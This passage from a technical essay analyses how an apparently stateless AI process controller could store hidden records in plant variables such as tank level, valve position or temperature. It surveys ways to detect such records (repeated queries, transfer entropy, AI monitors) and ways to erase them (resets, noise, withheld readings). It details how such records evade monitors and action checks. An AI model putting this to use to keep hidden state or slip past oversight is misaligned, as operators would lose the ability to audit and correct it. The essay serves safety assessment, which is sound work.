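If changing one input to a deterministic controller changes its output even once, the output depends on that input. But language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, sent each prompt twice before changing anything, because commercial models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Kim then counted only changes beyond those between identical calls as an effect of the new information.

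The same control works for the tank, but it takes many more queries. Suppose the controller opens the valve in 50% of calls when the tank is 49% full and in 60% of calls when it is 51% full. With the error rates used above, the engineer needs about 940 calls at each level to detect the difference.

To detect a record, the engineer should compare the total number of changed decisions with the number that change between identical repeats. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) changes only the race recorded for each person and applies McNemar's test, which compares how many predictions switch from yes to no with how many switch from no to yes. That suits a search for bias against one group, but it can miss a record. If a higher level makes the controller open the valve in 300 situations and close it in another 300, the changes balance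 and the test detects no effect.

#### Many variables

The buffer tank has few enough possible conditions to search fairly thoroughly. Its 41 levels, 101 valve positions, ten temperatures and ten inflows give about 414,000 combinations. A small neural network that took a millisecond per combination would need seven minutes. A language model that took five seconds per call would need 24 days, or less if the engineer ran many copies at once.

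This approach can't handle a warehouse with 200 stocks, so the engineer has to sample. If changing one stock affects the output in a fraction $p$ of situations, about $3/p$ randomly chosen pairs of queries give a 95% chance of finding at least one change. So if 3,000 pairs show no change, the dependence probably occurs in less than 0.1% of situations. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a response that occurs in one situation in a million, and such a response could still be important.

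The score also depends on where the situations come from. The draining rule scores about 50% on evenly spaced levels from 30% to 70%, but close to 100% on logged readings, because the level is almost always between 40% and 60% in operation. Logged situations show how the controller behaves in practice. Invented ones can reveal how it responds to events that haven't happened yet, but they should be physically possible, because we learn little about the plant from a network's output for a combination of readings that can't occur.

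Two carriers may also hold the same information. Martin and colleagues note that when several artifacts point to the same past observation, their information is redundant. If a controller responds when either of two stocks is high, and both are high, lowering only one won't change its response, so the engineer should change likely pairs together. The warehouse has 19,900 pairs, and the log can help narrow these to stocks that tend to move together.

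### Tracing influence with transfer entropy

If the monitor has no copy of the controller, it can look for influence in the logs. The transfer entropy from a variable $X$ to a variable $Y$ measures how much $X$'s past helps to predict $Y$'s present for someone who already knows $Y$'s past:

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t;\, X_{\text{past}} \mid Y_{\text{past}})$$

Streicher and Sandrock use it to trace faults to their source. They calculate it for pairs of variables, treat the results as a network of influences, and rank the variables with a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. In a simulated chemical plant, they varied the temperature of a reactor's cooling water at random. The measurement closest to the source ranked first by a wide margin.

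The method needs a lot of data. In their tests, the estimates became stable with more than about 2,000 samples, which take 33 hours to collect at one a minute. Even unrelated signals produce values above zero, so they compare each result with results from scrambled copies of the data. Using 19 copies gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and reducing it to 0.1% would take 999. At that lower rate, testing the 50 variables they recommend as a maximum would take almost 2.5 million estimates, before allowing for different time delays.

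Records make detection harder. Streicher and Sandrock searched delays of up to an hour and a half, but the controller may not use a record until a day after making it. If it uses the record once a day, 33 hours of data contain only one or two examples, however many readings the log holds. At that rate, collecting 2,000 separate uses would take five and a half years.

The definition of a stateless controller also limits what transfer entropy can establish. Once we know the present readings $y_t$, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the command $u_t$:

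$$I(u_t;\, \text{past} \mid y_t) = 0$$

This is true whether or not the readings contain a record. If we leave out the present readings, the past helps predict the command, but that is true of almost any controller whose earlier commands changed the plant. Transfer entropy can show that an old surge influenced today's command through the level, but it can't distinguish a record from the ordinary after-effects of control, and in many cases the two are the same thing. The equation is more useful when it doesn't hold, because a value reliably above zero means that the controller received something that isn't in the logged readings.

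James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show that the name "transfer entropy" can mislead. In one of their examples, two series $X$ and $Y$ consist of coin tosses, and a third series $Z$ is 1 when the previous two tosses differed and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropies from $X$ to $Z$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ are both zero, although $X$ and $Y$ together determine $Z$. The opposite error occurs in another example, where each new value of $Y$ is 1 if the previous values of $X$ and $Y$ differed and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is then one bit, although $X$'s past alone doesn't help predict $Y$.

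Querying a copy avoids the first of these errors. If an engineer changes one toss and keeps the other fixed, the output changes every time. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) explains the general reason, which is that transfer entropy measures observed correlation, while measuring a causal effect typically requires an intervention. In the tank, someone could intervene by turning the valve by hand, but with a copy the engineer can make the same intervention thousands of times without touching the plant.

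### AI models as monitors

Plants may increasingly rely on AI models to watch their data, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents on 20 fault scenarios in their acetone plant. Without the agents, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With three of the four models, and a separate check on each proposed action, it stopped in 5 to 8. This is a good result, because in four of the scenarios no single action that they evaluated could have kept the plant running.

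The agents had a lot of help from a statistical monitor that flagged abnormal data, a database that described how the equipment was connected, and a simulator that matched the plant exactly and checked some of the proposed actions. The type of check also mattered. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without any check, in 7 with fixed rules about which actions were allowed, and in 15 when a language model judged the actions.

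These checks all test whether an action is permitted, suits the present situation or would harm the plant. Raising a buffer tank's level from 40% to 60% could pass all of them and still leave a record.

Kim asked seven recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to diagnose another simulated chemical plant from a numerical summary, choosing among six conditions. They were right 64.67% of the time on average, compared with 83.33% for a simple statistical classifier. When they also received the classifier's diagnosis, their accuracy rose to 77.43%, still below the classifier's own. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model was initially wrong, and in 140 of those the model stayed wrong after seeing the classifier's diagnosis. Operators who add a language model to a working detector should therefore check that the combination is better than the detector alone.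 Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not reveal a record stored in the tank's level, because it would correctly label the plant's condition as normal operation.

A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE gave a worse result. In November 2026, the Swedish news site etn.se reported that AI agents had overseen a simulated timber-drying kiln, where they were meant to diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, which led to damaged wood in the simulation. None of the models tested identified the fault, and no alarm sounded. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the result is a warning but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

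A drifting sensor is hard to detect from its readings alone. If a controller holds the false reading at its setpoint, the reading looks normal while the true moisture moves away from the setpoint. Finding the fault requires comparing the readings with something else, such as a second sensor or a model of how fast wood dries. Residual tests are designed to find ordinary faults like this one, yet the agents missed it even though the timber was being ruined. A record stored in a tank level does no damage that would prompt someone to look for it.

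RISE's response is to give the agents more context. The work is part of a project that, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, runs until April 2029 and includes attaching descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits and which values are reasonable. For example, a temperature of 50 °C that is normal in a kiln would be alarming in a cooling system. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told etn.se that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. An agent watching the buffer tank would need tools that show it the list of readings the controller receives and give it a copy of the controller to query.

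## What would erase the record, and what can a safety argument then claim?

An engineer who doesn't want records in the plant can make them harder to write, shorten the time the plant holds them, or hide them from the controller. These measures all change how the plant runs too, and some do more harm than the records were likely to do.

### Making records harder to write

One option is to narrow the range of commands. DeepMind (2018) kept an AI system that controls cooling equipment within a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and accepted smaller energy savings. The system still saved about 30% on average, and DeepMind planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A safety argument that relied on the narrow range would have to be redone each time the range was widened.

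If a variable accumulates, limiting the controller's commands to a narrow range only slows down its writing. Suppose the tank's customer normally takes 30 points of level an hour, and the engineer limits the outflow to between 29.5 and 30.5. With a steady inflow of 30, the controller can still raise the level from 40% to 60% over 40 hours. The limit also leaves the controller little able to counter a surge. An extra inflow of 5 points an hour would push the level from 50% past 70% in about four and a half hours, even with the outflow at its maximum.

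Limiting the level itself works better. If the level must stay between 45% and 55%, one reading can carry at most 0.5 bits from the day before, compared with 2.1 bits when the level can use the full slack. The reading can still carry up to 2.4 bits from an hour before, and a tank at 50% has only a quarter as much room for a surge.

Coarser command steps remove small differences, such as two valve positions 0.4 points apart. They don't affect the draining rule, whose two positions are 60 points apart. They can also disable the steam valve's law, just as a sticky motor can. With steps of 0.2 °C, every move the law computed in response to a 2 °C disturbance would round to zero.

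The engineer could also have a simple level loop operate the outlet valve instead of the AI controller. *Performance Analysis of Robust Averaging Level Control*, by Rosander, Isaksson and colleagues, describes a suitable loop, although they designed it to smooth flows. The loop has no fixed setpoint, and the tank settles at a level that depends on the inflow, low for a small inflow and high for a large one. Once the tank has settled, the level therefore adds no information to the inflow reading. In the paper's example, settling takes two hours whatever the size of the change.

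They compared this loop with one that uses as much of the tank as possible to absorb each change and then slowly returns the tank to 50%. When the inflow jumped from 20% to 40% of its maximum, the outflow changed at 10 percentage points an hour under the level-following loop and 4 under the other. When it jumped from 20% to 90%, the rates were 35 and 49 respectively. If all starting and final flows are equally likely, the two loops do equally well on average. So this measure may smooth the flow almost as well, but it gives up whatever the AI controller gained by moving the outlet valve and the heater together.

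### Returning the level to 50% every shift

Suppose the AI controller keeps control of the outlet valve, but a separate program takes over the valve for the last hour of every eight-hour shift and brings the level to 50%. The inflow is 31.5 points an hour during one shift and 28.5 during the next.

Without the resets, the controller can hold the outflow at 30 throughout. The level climbs from 50% to 62% and comes back down, and the customer gets a steady supply. With the resets, the level is at 60.5% when the program takes over, so it has to let out 42 points in an hour. At the end of the next shift it has to cut the outflow to 18.

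Between two resets, as much water has to leave the tank as enters it, so the tank can't carry a surplus from one shift into another. Even if the program were given the surplus in advance and spread the correction over the whole shift, the outflow would be 31.5 in one shift and 28.5 in the next, the same as the inflow.

Some return of the tank level towards the middle is good practice anyway. Rosander and colleagues point out that a tank near its limit has to pass the next surge straight to the outlet, but also that a faster return makes the outflow less steady after every change.

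A careless reset can leave the record readable. If the program stops as soon as the level is within half a point of 50%, the level ends at 50.5% after a high level and 49.5% after a low one, and a good gauge can tell these apart. If the program instead aimed for a random level around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reader guessing whether the earlier level was high or low would be wrong about 40% of the time.

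The controller could also copy the record to another part of the plant before the reset. For example, it might request 2 °C of extra heat while the tank level is high, keep requesting it as long as the water is warm, and refill the tank to 60% when it regains control of the valve. The program therefore has to reset the level and the temperature together, with the AI controller disconnected. Fifteen minutes at the usual setpoint is enough to reset the temperature.

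Some building controllers already reset their valves for another reason. According to a support note from Schneider Electric, one model drives certain outputs to zero at least every 18 hours so that the actuator's real position matches the one in the software. The note recommends doing this when the fan is off and the dampers are shut, since outdoor air could otherwise push the room outside its temperature limits. If the software then returns the valve to its previous position, it also restores any record stored in that position.

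### Resetting the steam valve

The steam valve is harder to reset because its position corrects for the inflow temperature. With the inflow 2 °C too warm, each return to 0 brings back an error that the valve law needs about two hours to remove.

| How often a program returns the steam valve to 0 | Average temperature error |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 °C |
| Every 8 hours | 0.17 °C |
| Every hour | 1.1 °C |
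| Before every call | 1.95 °C |

In the last row, the valve reading is always 0, so the law becomes $u = -0.025T$, an ordinary static law with a very low gain.

Control engineers can return a valve to a middle position without losing control by adding a second valve. *A feedforward approach to mid-ranging control* (Hägglund, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small, precise valve handles quick changes and a large one slowly takes over until the small valve is back at, say, 50%. This moves the stored number to the large valve but doesn't erase it. The move may still be an improvement, because the large valve can be run by a simple regulatory loop whose rule an engineer can write down, and the program can leave that valve's position out of the AI controller's readings.

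But large valves tend to stick, and a loop that keeps correcting a sticky valve makes it move in jerks. Hägglund's remedy is to let the small valve sit anywhere within a band, such as 40% to 60%, without moving the large valve to re-center it. This is sensible control, but it recreates the slack. If positions are 0.4 percentage points apart, the band holds 51 values, or 5.7 bits.

### Adding small random changes

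Random changes are easy to make and effective at erasing records stored in fine differences. Moving the outlet valve by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point leaves only about 0.02 bits of a record that depended on a 0.4-point difference.

Noise does not hide large differences well. For a reader to confuse a level of 40% with one of 60% three times in ten, the level would need a random spread of 19 points, which would put it outside the slack more than a third of the time. Martin and colleagues prove that noise can remove every artifact from a simulated world, but they count an observation as an artifact only if it identifies a past event with certainty. A reading that is right 99% of the time about which of two equally likely events happened does not meet that definition, yet it still carries 0.92 bits of information about the event.

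A controller that refreshes its record also removes some of the added noise. In the earlier example, the record lasted about 30 years on average when the controller steered the level back to 40% or 60%. Doubling the strength of the disturbances would cut this to about two weeks, which is still a long time for a record to last. To double it, a program would have to vary the outflow at random by about 6% from hour to hour.

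### Hiding readings that the task doesn't need

A controller can't act directly on a reading it doesn't receive, and withholding a reading can improve performance. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives an example from driving, using models that learn by copying an expert. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it, one model receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on, because the two nearly always occur together in the training data. A second model receives the picture with the dashboard masked, so it can't make this mistake.

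Which reading to remove isn't always obvious. The 2019 paper proposes training policies that use different subsets of the inputs, then intervening to find out which subset is right. It confirmed the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

The tank controller needs to know the level to prevent an overflow, but the program could report it only as "below 30%", "normal" or "above 70%". This would hide any record within the slack. However, the controller couldn't respond to a surge until the tank had almost no room left, and the outflow would then have to change abruptly.

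Splitting the controller in two has a smaller drawback. One part receives the level and sets the outlet valve. The other sets the temperature without receiving the level, so a record in the level can't switch the heating directly. The heating part does lose some useful information, because a fuller tank takes longer to warm.

The engineer also has to check whether the remaining readings reveal the hidden one. Suppose a level loop sets the outflow to the inflow plus a tenth of the amount by which the level exceeds 50%. If the inflow is 30 and the valve position implies an outflow of 31, the level must be 60%.

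### Why some dependence has to remain

Feedback control itself makes later commands depend on earlier ones. Take a plant with one variable and a controller that responds in proportion to it:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t$$

Raising the command $u_t$ by one unit raises $x_{t+1}$ by $b$ and changes the next command by $-Kb$. The change in the next command is zero only if $b = 0$, so that commands don't affect the plant, or $K = 0$, so that the controller doesn't respond to the plant. For the water temperature under the law $u = -4T$, a command that is 1 °C too high makes the water about 0.095 °C warmer a minute later, and the next command is 0.38 °C lower. The controller is responding to its own earlier command, and this same response keeps the temperature under control.

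A controller could avoid this by measuring only the inflow and not the tank's level. It could not then correct its errors, and the level would drift until the tank overflowed or ran dry.

Engineers can still shorten the dependence to a single step by choosing $K = a/b$, which removes the whole deviation at once, but control that tight would defeat the purpose of a buffer tank.

### A memory that people can read

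Designers could give the controller an official place to keep a record instead of trying to remove every one. The program would save a short note after each call, add it to the next readings, and log it. For the tank, the note might contain the draining flag, the running sum of temperature errors and the last operator instruction.

The main benefit is that erasing the other records does less harm to control. Because the note holds the sum, a program can hide the steam valve's position from the controller without bringing back the standing error. The controller also has less reason to signal through the tank, as Doyle argued for controllers joined by a wire.

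A network that learned to keep a record in the tank level before it received a note may continue to do so afterward. The note gives it less reason to use the level, but training puts little pressure on it to stop, because a record kept within the slack incurs almost no penalty.

A small note could also be hard to interpret. If the controller used something like Grover and Sahai's colour scheme, an auditor would find only the word "red" in the log, which means little without the level. Named fields with fixed meanings would make the note easier to interpret, though a trained controller could still use a field for something else.

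Software memory also has risks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that an AI agent's memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the agent stores something temporary and later treats it as established fact. In the tank, the controller could note from one faulty reading that the inflow has stopped, and might act on that note for hours. The paper recommends explicit controls on what an agent writes to memory, how long it keeps entries, when it retrieves them and how it deletes them.

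An 8-bit note also makes testing slower, because it multiplies the tank's 414,000 combinations of readings by 256. An exhaustive offline search of a small network then takes 29 hours instead of seven minutes, which is still practical. The same search isn't practical for a language model that takes five seconds per call.

A note seems worthwhile when the task needs memory, as long as the controller has the note from the start of training and the engineers also restrict the plant variables. For a task that needs no memory, a note mostly adds something else to check.

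### What statelessness does and doesn't establish

Some safety proposals already rely on statelessness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would answer questions instead of pursuing goals. Each question would go to a "fresh instance" with no memory of earlier queries, because a lasting internal state could support hidden goals. The paper accepts that a hidden agent might reconstruct such a state from information in the question, and suggests leaving out any reference to the AI itself. It also warns that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into later queries would turn it into an agent.

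A plant controller can't follow this advice because it needs the level reading. That reading reflects what the AI did an hour ago, even though it doesn't mention the AI. The effects of each output on the plant carry into the next query.

A safety argument can include the claim that a stateless controller is a fixed function of its input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as giving a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so for a language model the distribution stays fixed. The argument can also include the claim that the software stores nothing between calls, provided that someone has checked the surrounding code and replayed the logs. Together these claims make offline tests of a copy trustworthy.

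They don't establish that behaviour is independent of history, which would require

$$P(u_t \mid \text{past}) = P(u_t)$$

This equation no longer holds if the plant keeps even a single record. A stateless controller can also follow a course of action over many calls, because the tank level can indicate which stage it has reached. Restarting the software doesn't return the controller to a known condition. If it behaves strangely because the tank is at 60%, it will behave the same way after a restart, because the level will not have changed.

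### What an assessor would need

To say more than this, an assessor needs a list of the plant variables that have slack, how long each one can hold a record, and which commands depend on it. For the buffer tank, the list might begin like this:

| Reading | Slack | How long a record lasts if the controller doesn't refresh it | Dependence to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 30% to 70% | About a day, for 40% against 60% | Outlet valve and temperature setpoint |
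| Temperature | About 2 °C | 6 minutes with the temperature loop on | Outlet valve and temperature setpoint |
| Outlet valve | Wide, until the tank fills or drains | Until the controller next has to move it | Outlet valve and temperature setpoint |
| Inflow | The controller can't change it | No record | None, unless the outflow returns upstream |

The assessor should measure these times with the controller running as well as disconnected, because a controller that keeps refreshing a record can make it last for decades instead of a day. The list also has to include sensors that average their readings, running sums in the regulatory loops, and material still in the pipes, which may reach a sensor later.

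If the plant has scheduled resets, the assessor can test them. In a simulation, the controller runs the tank through two very different shifts. The program then resets the level, the temperature and the valve, and both runs continue with the same inflow. If the commands after the reset differ by more than chance would explain, some information about the earlier shifts survived the reset. If they match over many such pairs, the assessor can claim that, for the kinds of history tested, the controller's behaviour doesn't depend on what it did before the last reset. The test is simpler because a stateless controller has no software memory to clear. The claim lasts until someone retrains the controller, adds a reading or changes the reset.
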